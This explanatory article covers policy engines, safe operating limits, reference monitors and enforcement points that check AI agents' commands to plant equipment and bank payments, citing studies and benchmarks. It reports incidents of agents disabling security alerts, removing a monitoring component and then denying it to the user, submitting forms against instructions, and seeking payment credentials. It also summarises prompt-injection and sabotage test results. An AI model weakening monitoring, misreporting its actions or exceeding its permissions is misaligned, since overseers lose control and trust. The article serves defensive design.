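# Policy engines, operating limits and staged testing for AI agents that control machines or money

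## How AI agents reach machines and money

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing actions and issuing them as commands or tool calls. A tool call is a short structured message that names a function and gives the values to run it with. Many functions only search the web or edit a file. Others lead to an actuator, which is anything that turns a command into an effect: a valve, motor, robot joint, bank transfer or market order. An agent's mistake in calling one of these functions can overheat a vessel or pay the wrong company.

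Engineers and banks therefore place checks between AI agents and the machines or money they control. Some are new software, some are protective equipment that plants had long before language models existed, and some are people. A check's position along the command's route determines what it can stop.

### From a tool call to a valve

Industrial plants ran automatically long before AI agents arrived, and the basic unit of that automation is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, or target value, and sends a command to an actuator. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery in a fixed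 cycle. Loops can be nested, with the output of one setting the target of another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

Supervisory control sits above the controllers. It is software on a central server that collects their readings, shows them to operators on screens and sends new setpoints back to the controllers. A refinery or chemical plant on one site usually uses a distributed control system for this. Pipelines and power grids, which stretch over long distances, use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Conventional control consists of the non-AI controllers and the operators who run the process without an agent.

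Plants also divide their networks into layers. In the widely used Purdue model, sensors and actuators are at Level 0, controllers at Level 1, supervisory control at Level 2, site operations at Level 3 and the business network at Level 4. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a Level 4 device cannot communicate directly with Levels 2, 1 or 0. An agent on an office computer or in the cloud therefore starts several layers away from any valve.

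Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, built and measured a working command path. An operator types "Set temperature to 80 °C." The language model's instructions list the variables it can use, with each one's PLC address and data type. The model picks one of three tools (read, write or adjust) and fills in the address and the value 80. An ordinary Python function then connects to the PLC through OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment, and overwrites the stored number. The result goes back to the model, which reports to the operator.

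In that demonstrator, the workstation was connected directly to the PLC. In a layered plant, the agent would write the new setpoint to the supervisory server, which would pass it down to the PLC. The AI takes no further part. If the vessel is at 65 °C and the new setpoint is 80 °C, the PLC opens the steam valve on its next cycle and keeps adjusting it until the sensor reads 80 °C, whether or not that setpoint is sensible.

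The team gave fifty commands to each of five models. OpenAI's GPT-5 models carried out 96% to 98% of them correctly, and two open-weight models managed 90%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the kinds of error are more useful than the rates. When told to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 left out a minus sign and raised it by 10. Another model ran an increase of 20 twice. A third took "drop motorspeed 5" as an order to set the speed to 5. All three errors were well-formed commands to a permitted variable. The first two left the speed 20 units too high, which may still be well within the motor's limits, in which case a check that looks only at the value would let the command through.

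Hofmann and colleagues then moved the system to a real spray-coating machine with a robot arm. The model turned the request "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed" into two calls. One raised the speed variable, and the other wrote "Apply Coating" to a variable, which makes the PLC start a fixed sequence. The machine also stores a minimum and a maximum for each parameter. The model can read these limits, but reading them does not stop it from exceeding them, so something else has to enforce them.

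An agent's actions could be checked at the tool server, the program that turns tool calls into machine commands. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated factory in which each module has its own tool server. Only the server stores the machine's address; the model receives each tool's name, description and input format. Additional software removes from the agent's list any tool that cannot work in the factory's current state, such as an inspection before a plate is in the inspection module. This prevents pointless attempts but does not check whether a possible action would be harmful.

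### From a tool call to a bank transfer

A payment also begins with a tool call. An agent that handles a company's supplier invoices, for example, calls a payment tool with the payee's account number, the amount, the currency and a reference. The tool server attaches a credential, such as a secret key from the company's bank or payment processor, and sends the request. The bank checks the credential and the balance, and screens the payment against its fraud and sanctions rules. It then debits the account and sends an instruction through a payment network to the payee's bank, which credits the payee's account. A market order takes a similar route through a broker to an exchange.

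When an AI agent pays an invoice, the bank receives a valid request from a customer and has no sensor to detect whether the invoice was genuine. The credential authorizes the payment, so any program that holds it can spend the money, whatever task its owner gave it. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment processors, and looked for cryptocurrency, to pay for a phone number.

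### Two kinds of agent

The agents in these examples are language models that take in a description of the situation, choose a tool, read the result and repeat until they reach the goal. They are appealing because they can handle events nobody programmed for. In the factory simulation of Köhle and colleagues, a conveyor segment reported success but moved nothing. A version of the system with one coordinating agent sent the plates around the blocked segment in all ten runs, although it had no fault-handling code. Because these agents are so flexible, nobody can list in advance everything they will try.

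Reinforcement-learning controllers are much narrower, because engineers train each one for a single process. The controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions score best on a numerical measure such as energy use. It reads a fixed set of sensors and outputs a fixed set of setpoints or valve positions. It does not read text or call tools. Because its outputs are few and known, engineers can write limits for all of them. The main worry is that the plant may enter a condition that the training did not cover.

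### What plants use in late 2026

Most AI in control rooms gives advice. Honeywell sells an assistant that predicts alarms from live plant data, and operators decide how to respond. In pilots at companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead, according to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*. At a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas, it forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm, BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reported.

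The chemical company Evonik announced on November 9, 2026 that it had put AI-based process models into live use in Marl and Antwerp. The models draw on more than a million pre-calculated simulations to recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing reported that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on such a model. Under Evonik's published method, operators review each recommendation before adjusting anything. The company is still developing automatic transfer to the control system, which would create a write path (a route by which a command can reach an actuator) that a model that only recommends does not have.

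Some industrial plants already use AI in a closed loop, meaning it changes setpoints without a person in between. Reinforcement-learning controllers from Yokogawa run part of a Saudi Aramco gas plant, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. Andrew Waycott, president of the software vendor TwinThread, told IIoT World that customers had run closed-loop quality optimization for five years with nobody adjusting the setpoints. He argues that control systems already stop operators from entering dangerous setpoints, so an AI held to the same limits carries the same risk. But according to the same interview, an operator makes a change about once an hour and waits for the result, while the AI adjusts continuously. Limits that suit an operator's occasional changes may be too loose for a continuous stream of small ones.

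Some of the larger claims are about trials, or about agents that leave important decisions to people. In January 2026, the petrochemical company Borouge and Honeywell announced "autonomous operations" that were a proof of concept in a live plant. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports potential gains of "up to" 20%. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing agents that will "recommend or initiate" corrective actions while staff keep the critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. Emerson's newest agents work in simulation and planning software, and the user acts on the results, according to Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026).

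Industrial agents do more coordination than control, and their use in production "remains limited", according to TechTarget, a technology trade publisher. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports similarly limited use in software development, based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. None reported production use at the top two levels of a six-level scale of autonomy. One safety-regulated company had an experimental agent pipeline for risk assessment, but it could not supply the documented bounds on the system's behaviour that safety-related use required. Plant operators have, if anything, more reason for caution than programmers, because a new setpoint takes effect as soon as the controller reads it, whereas programmers can test generated code before they release it.

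### How physical and financial actuators differ

| Actuator | Speed | Reversal | How harm shows | If the command never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve on a heated vessel | The valve moves in seconds; the temperature follows over minutes | The setpoint can go back; a ruined batch cannot | Sensors and alarms, if they work | The old setpoint stays in force, which may be dangerous |
| Robot joint | Milliseconds | None after a collision | At once | The arm can usually stop, though it may be holding a load |
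| Bank transfer | Seconds to days | Sometimes, if the payee or the payee's bank cooperates | Often only when someone reconciles the accounts or complains | A bill goes unpaid for a while |
| Market order | Milliseconds to seconds | Only through an opposite trade at the new price | Quickly, in positions and losses | An open position stays exposed to the market |

The last column has the largest effect on how engineers design a check. Refusing every doubtful payment does little harm, since most bills can wait a day. But many industrial processes run continuously, and NIST notes that operators often have to schedule a stop days or weeks ahead. If a reactor is overheating and the agent sends a command to add cooling, a check that crashes and blocks the command makes matters worse. A plant therefore needs a planned return to conventional control or to a safe state for every point at which a command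 can fail to get through.

### Why training and instructions are not enough

A developer can also try to limit the agent by training it to behave well and giving it written instructions. Two disclosures from October 2026 illustrate the weakness of relying on these methods.

On October 20, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during coding work. The first had been told not to send messages while searching Slack, the workplace chat program, and took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The second removed a monitoring component so its program would match a reference version, then told the user it had not. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*,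 OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its Claude models on live websites. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another case, a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

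None of these agents was running a plant or paying bills, and Anthropic rated the real-world impact of its cases as minimal. A handful of incidents also can't establish a failure rate. But Haiku had the right instruction and still misjudged which click was the last one, and an agent with a payment tool could make the same mistake about a "confirm" step. A rule outside the model that blocked the submission request would have worked whatever the model expected. OpenAI's second case shows that an agent's own account of its actions cannot serve as proof, and both OpenAI cases are a reason to keep the checks where the agent cannot edit them. Anthropic said that alignment training alone may not prevent unintended actions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported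 cases in the company's tests, though known cases are the easiest to block.

### The checks in the order a command meets them

Before an agent may write anything, its operator can test it in a digital twin, a simulation of the particular plant or machine that the plant's own data keeps up to date. The next step is shadow mode, in which the agent receives live inputs and the operator records its proposed actions but executes none of them. Once the agent is live, a command meets some or all of the following checks, roughly in this order:

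1. A policy engine, which is software outside the agent, compares the proposed action with explicit rules and returns a decision. One such rule is an allowlist: the setpoints, payees or instruments on which the agent may act. The enforcement point, a place in the command path, carries out the decision. It protects only the write paths that run through it.
2. Numerical limits apply next, often as rules in the same engine. For a process they form the safe operating range: the values, rates and combinations of values within which it may run. For money they are transaction caps on the size, number or running total of payments or orders.
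3. A person approves or rejects the actions that the rules reserve for human judgment.
4. In robots and other fast systems, a runtime filter uses the current state and a model of the machine's motion to correct or block the command.
5. Interlocks, fixed rules in the control equipment, prevent or stop an action under stated conditions, for example by keeping a burner off while its fan is not running.
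6. A safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, brings the process to a safe state if it crosses a set threshold. Bank transfers have no close equivalent; the bank's fraud screening comes nearest.
7. After the command, a separate measurement or account record confirms the effect. If the effect is missing or wrong, the fallback takes over.

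## How a policy engine decides on a proposed action

The policy engine is the first check on a live agent's command. It runs outside the agent, so neither the agent's reasoning nor a malicious instruction in a document the agent reads can change its rules. The same kind of engine can protect a reactor or a bank account, because in both cases it decides whether a particular agent may take a particular action on a particular target at that moment.

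### One decision, step by step

Suppose an agent calls a tool to set a vessel's temperature to 80 °C. The enforcement point, a program between the agent and the tool, holds the call before it reaches the plant. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that does this by wrapping the functions that common agent frameworks use to run their tools. FORGE also wraps two libraries for web requests, in case an agent's code contacts a service directly.

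The call then has to become a structured request with fixed fields: who is asking, for what action, on which target and with what value. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, use a translator, which they call a connector, for each tool. If the connector leaves out a field, no rule can test it. The platform that runs the agent has to supply the agent's identity, because an agent that could name itself in the call could pick the identity with the loosest rules.

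Next, the engine collects the facts it needs to apply the rules. It should read them from a trusted record, such as the plant's server or the company's ledger, regardless of what the agent says. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this in a simulated airline help desk where a user lies to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Agents handled the case correctly in at most 1 of 16 runs without an outside check, and in all 16 with a check that looked up the booking in the database.

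The engine evaluates the rules and decides whether to allow the action, deny it, modify it (by lowering a value, for instance) or escalate it to a person. In Millstone and colleagues' design, an escalated request waits where the agent cannot reach it and is denied if nobody answers in time.

The enforcement point carries out the decision, and the system logs the request and the result, including refusals. In one of FORGE's tests, the median decision took less than a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action.

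There are practical reasons to have one component decide on an action and another enforce the decision. Since the engine only returns an answer, an engineer can test a new policy on last month's logged requests with no machine attached. The enforcement point can hold the credentials for the plant or the bank account, so that the agent has none. It also needs a rule for what to do if the engine crashes. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, block every action in that case. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that a bug in a check would not stop legitimate work. Blocking suits payments, but a plant also needs a fallback in case a cooling command is blocked.

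*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an industrial version on a low-humidity air-handling plant with commercial equipment. Every setpoint change goes through the same code, which checks whether the target is on the list for that run, whether the value is in range, whether a person has written to the plant recently and whether the change fits the plant's limits for automated changes. The code then writes the value, reads it back and logs the command.

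Siemens offers a product for the same place in the command path. The company says in *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer* that the product checks each AI suggestion against the machine's current condition, its interlocks, the permissions in force and the plant's own rules before letting it through to a PLC. Siemens also claims that the layer prevents unsafe commands and resolves conflicts between several AI systems, but gives no test results for these claims. The product can apply only the plant rules that somebody has written for it.

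### A small policy and two requests

The policy below covers one setpoint and one kind of payment. The numbers are invented, and the brackets show where the engine gets each fact.

```
Start from DENY. Only a PERMIT rule can change that.
FORBID beats every other rule.
ESCALATE and MODIFY only tighten a permitted request.

PERMIT    process agent, change setpoint, vessel 3 temperature
          if vessel 3 is in automatic mode             [plant server]

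FORBID    any agent, change setpoint, any target
          if a person changed this setpoint
          in the last hour                             [plant server]

MODIFY    any agent, change setpoint, any temperature
          if the change is more than 5 °C              [plant server]
          then limit it to 5 °C

PERMIT    invoice agent, pay, any payee
          if an unpaid invoice has this account,
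          amount and reference                         [ledger]

ESCALATE  any agent, pay, any payee
          if the amount is above €10,000
          then ask the finance manager
```

The process agent asks for 80 °C on vessel 3. The plant server shows a current setpoint of 65 °C, automatic mode, and no manual change in the past three hours. The PERMIT rule applies and the FORBID rule does not. The requested change is 15 °C, so the MODIFY rule cuts it to 5 °C and the enforcement point writes 70 °C. The enforcement point also has to tell the agent the new value, or the agent will plan its next steps around a setpoint of 80 °C.

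The invoice agent asks to pay €18,400 for invoice 4471, which the ledger lists at €1,840. No PERMIT rule matches, so the request stays denied. The ESCALATE rule for amounts above €10,000 doesn't apply, because it covers only payments that a PERMIT rule matches. If the ledger had also shown €18,400, the engine would have sent the request to the finance manager. The engine could in principle correct the amount to €1,840, but a tenfold error may indicate another problem with the payment, and refusing it does little harm.

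The policy still allows the full 15 °C step within seconds if the process agent immediately repeats its request. The current setpoint is now 70 °C, so a second request raises it to 75 °C and a third to 80 °C. The engine applies the policy correctly each time, so the policy itself needs a rule about earlier changes.

### Policy languages, defaults and precedence

Companies can write their rules in an existing language such as Rego, which is used by Open Policy Agent, an open-source, general-purpose policy engine. A Rego rule reads structured data and can return structured data, so one result can contain a decision, a reason and a corrected value.

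Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, is narrower. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), each Cedar rule is a "permit" or a "forbid" with a scope (who, which action, which resource) and optional "when" or "unless" conditions. A schema lists the users, actions and attributes that exist, and a validator rejects any rule that refers to anything not in the schema. In a plant with thousands of similar tag names, this would catch many typing errors, but it would not catch a valid tag for the wrong valve.

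Cedar returns only allow or deny, so developers who want more outcomes attach notes to the rules. *OpenKedge* (2026) uses rules with such notes to send a request to a person. The one-hour rule in the example above is based on an *OpenKedge* rule that forbids an agent from changing something a person changed in the past hour, unless the agent has a high enough trust score.

Cedar denies a request unless at least one permit applies, as *RAISE* (2026) notes. In Rego, the policy's author has to write that default. Default deny matters most when the system changes. If an integrator adds a tool and nobody updates the policy, default deny blocks the tool until someone does, while default allow lets the agent use it. Default deny is practical for an agent that controls a dozen setpoints. It is much harder to apply to a coding agent that may run any command, and in *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin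 and colleagues (2026) let such an agent do whatever their rules did not forbid.

In most of these systems, a denial overrides a permission. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that adding a permissive rule to their system can never cancel an existing denial and that the order of the rules makes no difference. A technician who adds a permission for one pump therefore can't accidentally disable an older prohibition. Millstone and colleagues also divide rule-writing between the owner of the data, who sets the most that any agent may do, and the agent's builder, who can only narrow those limits. A plant could similarly have its process safety engineers set the outer limits.

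### Rules that need memory

Cedar is stateless by design. It evaluates each request using the facts supplied with it and keeps no record of earlier requests, but many useful rules depend on what has already happened. A counter and a clock are enough for the climbing setpoint, and the air-handling plant in *Narrow and Deep* has hourly and cumulative limits as well as a waiting time between changes.

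Other rules depend on what the agent has already read. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The request does not specify the account or the amount. A plain list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and the agent could then send any sum to anyone. Sapien's policy requires the agent to fetch the transaction list first, and then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

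Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent, and checked which attacks their policies would still permit. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and web pages to redirect an agent. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the policies ruled out 62% to 85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did.

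Sistla and colleagues' system, Tether, keeps its record of past actions in labels on files. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The two upload requests are identical to a stateless engine. When the agent copies the inventory, Tether also applies the inventory's "sensitive" label to the report, so it allows the first upload and denies the second.

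FORGE instead keeps a graph of events, in which each message, tool call and result is linked to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language that can follow these links through any number of steps. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. A company could write a similar rule to block payments to an account number that came from an email and is not in the supplier register.

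In a small test of the email rule, an agent warned against leaks in its instructions sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues used stricter rules about where each value came from. The attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. That drop in finished tasks would be too large for a busy accounts department.

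A policy engine's memory of past events can include too much or too little. FORGE links each new message to everything in the agent's conversation, which causes some needless refusals, but a missing link would hide a real danger. Tether treats an agent that searches a whole disk as having read every secret file on it, and then blocks much of what the agent does next. If two payment requests arrive together and the engine judges both before recording either, each may look like the first of the day. To prevent this, FORGE delays a decision until its records include every earlier event that bears on the action.

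### Fixed rules and model judges

Some developers use a second language model to check the proposed action. The model takes in the action, and sometimes a written policy, and outputs a verdict on whether the action should go ahead. It can assess things that a rule over structured data cannot, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a report, because a rule can only test facts that a program can look up.

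Sistla and colleagues compared the two on recorded runs of coding agents, some harmless and some with a hidden sabotage task. The judge was Auto Mode, the safety reviewer in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5. They tested it with its default instructions and again with Tether's full policy in its instructions.

| Check | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs interrupted (of 1,590) |
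|---|---|---|
| Tether's fixed rules | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Model judge, default instructions | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Model judge with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

When given the policy, the judge interrupted harmless work less than Tether did, but it sometimes allowed connections to addresses that the policy excluded. It also missed attacks inside scripts, because the command line did not show what a script would do. Tether first runs each command in a disposable copy of the system and observes its effects. Some of the judge's verdicts on the same run changed when the team repeated the test.

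The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can trace, and because the team had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. In the wider collections, fixed rules would have missed 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because those runs could only be judged by reading content, for example to spot sabotage in a file that the agent was allowed to edit.

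The two kinds of check also fail differently. An attacker can exploit a gap in a rule every time until someone finds it, and then one correction closes it. A judge's mistakes are irregular, so an agent that keeps rephrasing a refused request may eventually get it approved. A judge also reads text that an attacker may have written to influence its decision.

Hybrid engines limit what the model does. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), programs look up most of the facts, and a model fills in those that require reading, choosing from a fixed list of values. For example, it might classify a payee's account number as coming from the user or from an untrusted email. Fixed rules then decide on the action. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a rule or a new outcome, but it can still lead the model to pick the wrong value, and the rules will then apply as written to a false fact.

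On the AgentDyn benchmark, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, ActGov cut the attack success rate from 8.6% to 0.7%, but it also cut completion of ordinary tasks from 76.7% to 60.0%. When Zhang and colleagues applied a policy developed on a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. Rules that fit one set of jobs can be almost useless for another. This is less of a problem in a plant, where the equipment and permitted actions change slowly. A plant's policy engine also has less need for a model to extract information, since it can read a valve position or operating mode directly. Extraction is hard to avoid when the information comes from invoices, contracts or emails.

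### Whether blocking an action can help the agent succeed

Reddy and colleagues tested whether safety checks, which usually reduce performance somewhat, could also improve it. They used the airline help desk from the τ²-bench benchmark, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed command, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. The PLC in Hofmann and colleagues' demonstrator was similarly permissive. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues examined, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

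Four small programs, called gates, read the database before each change. They checked whether a booking qualified for cancellation, whether baggage charges were right, whether the agent was trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before editing it. When a gate blocked a change, it returned a reason, and the agent could try something else.

On 50 tasks with five attempts each, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model succeeded in 29.6% of attempts without the gates and 42.0% with them. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose more, from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate had blocked something, as one would expect if the gates caused it.

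GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team did not repeat that test. Palumbo and colleagues found some support for this result using their own, larger set of rules. Across three models, including GPT-5.2, average success on the airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse. These models are no longer the best available, and the gates have less to correct when a model breaks fewer rules.

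The gain is smaller when the tools already refuse many forbidden changes, as they do in the benchmark's retail tasks. On those tasks, FORGE raised average success by only about one point, and Reddy and colleagues' gates lowered it from 62.5% to 57.8% on a small sample, largely because of a mistake in a gate. Gates also can't make an agent recover from a refusal. On one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed every time.

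Whether a policy engine's checks raise or lower the completion rate can depend on how success is defined. In Millstone and colleagues' trials with simulated office systems, their checks cut the rate of leaks and forbidden changes from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but that measure includes work that broke the rules along the way. When only useful work that stayed within the rules was counted, completion rose by about 22 percentage points. This stricter measure is the sensible one for a payment or a setpoint, because a task that includes a forbidden step has failed even if it is finished.

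### Errors in the rules

Reddy and colleagues checked each gate's refusals against the correct solutions. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Both gates always gave the same answer for the same facts, so consistency is no evidence that a rule is correct. To check a rule, someone has to compare its refusals with what should have happened.

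People introduce many errors when they turn written procedures into rules. An operating procedure might say to heat the vessel slowly once the level is steady. A rule needs a heating rate in degrees per minute, a definition of "steady" and the name of the right level sensor. A process engineer can supply these details, which a programmer working from the document would have to guess. The engineer may also know of exceptions, such as start-up, that the procedure doesn't mention.

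Language models can write a first draft of a policy engine's rules. Mondl and colleagues had a model write Cedar rules from an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the 88 by hand. One program checked the model's rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model checked whether they matched the original text. The model's rules covered more of the policy than the hand-coded version, but on ordinary tasks, with the hand-coded protections already in place, they stopped 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. Most runs that only read records went through. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. Those rules may be sensible, but an agent that never meets them can never update a record, and Mondl and colleagues warn that developers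 respond to such friction by switching the protection off.

When a model has translated a text into rules, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the text has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. These checks do not prove that the translation is correct.

Formal verification can prove the narrower claim that a policy program meets its stated conditions. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model turns a plain-language request into a policy program and a set of formal conditions. It asks the user about ambiguities, and the system tests the program on examples. A verifier then tries to prove that every input meeting the starting conditions produces a result meeting the required ones. For the invoice policy, it could prove that the program allows a payment only when the account, amount and reference all match an unpaid invoice.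 The proof would cover every possible payment, including those the tests didn't try.

The proof would still hold if a fraudster had put a false invoice in the ledger, or if the company had also meant to require a purchase order but nobody had written that condition down. Miculicich and colleagues say a person must confirm that the conditions express what the user wants. VeriGuard also uses a model to extract the program's inputs while the agent is running, and the proof does not cover that step. In their experiments, the attack success rate had fallen to zero before they added the proof, so the results don't show how much the proof contributed.

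Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of Tether's policy for any sequence of actions, including that data marked secret never leaves the local network. These proofs have a similar limit, because they assume that Tether correctly identifies what each command does. An AI agent that the team set to attack an early version succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because the tracing software missed hard links, which are second names for the same file. The team fixed the tracing, and by the third version the attacks no longer worked.

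## Making every command pass through the check

A policy engine can block only the commands that reach it. If an agent can also change a setpoint through a maintenance script or a second tool server, even good rules won't protect the PLC from that change.

### Three requirements from 1972

Security researchers met this problem when people with different security clearances began to share one computer. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) advised the US Air Force on how to protect such machines from a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program. An agent misled by a hidden instruction is in much the same position as that user. Anderson proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always be invoked, and be small enough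 for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson reasoned that programs allowed to skip the monitor become part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and small. Size matters because nobody can confirm that a mechanism works in every case if it is too large to examine. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system suspended its memory checks while most of its own code ran, and that code, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to verify.

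In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called the always-invoked requirement "complete mediation", meaning that the system must check authority for every access to every object. For an agent, the most important objects are the actuators, so every write path to them must run through an enforcement point. If a forgotten script has its own connection to a valve, the plant's protection depends on that script too, even if no one has reviewed it.

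The other two requirements also apply to AI agents. OpenAI's agents could edit their own monitoring, and they weakened it. People can review a short set of fixed rules line by line, but nobody can analyse everything a language model might do, so a model used as the judge cannot meet the size requirement.

### Five places to check a command

| Enforcement point | What the check can read | What it misses |
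|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The tool's name, the values and the conversation | Effects that occur outside a tool call |
| A gateway in front of the tools | The full content of each request sent through it | Tools and connections that do not use the gateway |
| The agent's operating system | Files opened, programs started and network addresses contacted | The meaning of a request, such as an amount or a setpoint |
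| A network proxy in front of the PLC | The type of command, its target and its value | Commands that start inside the control network |
| The control application | The setpoint, the operating mode and who last changed it | Commands sent straight to the PLC |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares eight designs to work out how much the software positions cover. One design has no check, three use a gateway, and three put the check inside the agent's software, one of them with a gateway added. The other puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every program's use of files and the network.

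In theory, a plain gateway checks one of the 15 paths, the tool calls that travel over HTTP, or three if the company also routes its local tool servers through it. Checks inside the agent's software cover five paths. Adding a gateway gives those checks more information about each request but doesn't cover any more paths. A kernel check could cover 13. Five of the paths can be checked only in the kernel. Broadly, these involve work that continues outside a tool call or that another program does on the agent's behalf.

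Toyoda and colleagues then ran all eight designs with real products. They replayed a fixed list of 15 actions without a language model, so that every run was identical. They recorded what happened with a separate kernel sensor and did not accept any product's own log as proof. Before each run, the system had to refuse a forbidden action to show that the check was working.

The design with both an in-software check and a gateway checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or opened network connections. ActPlane, a policy engine that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Together the two would have checked 14 of the 15. ActPlane checked fewer actions than is theoretically possible from the kernel because it monitors only some kinds of kernel event.

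The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so Toyoda and colleagues judged coverage of the other 11 by analysis. They also measured only whether a check examined an action, and a check can examine a harmful action and still allow it. Their classification of existing products is still useful to a buyer. Gateways, which cover the fewest paths, were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level system they found that they could test as a policy control.

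### Whether wider coverage stops more violations

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether kernel coverage makes a difference when an agent breaks a rule. The study used 38 rules from real software projects, such as a requirement to run the tests before saving a change to the project's history. For each rule, an agent generated two runs that complied and three that did not. In one violation, the tool call itself broke the rule. In the other two, the forbidden effect happened inside something the call started. Another agent then continued each run under one of five checks.

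| Check | Violations put right (of 114) | Compliant runs wrongly stopped (of 76) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reviewing each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane, refusals without a reason | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane, refusals with a reason | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

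ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three checks on tool calls detected 34% to 40%. All the checks performed about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call checks caught almost nothing when the effect was hidden inside an innocent-looking program.

When ActPlane gave the agent no reasons, it still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent went on to comply in only 31.4% of those cases. When ActPlane gave a reason, such as a message that the tests had not been run, the agent complied in 97.7%. A gateway or proxy that guards a plant should therefore also return the reason for a refusal.

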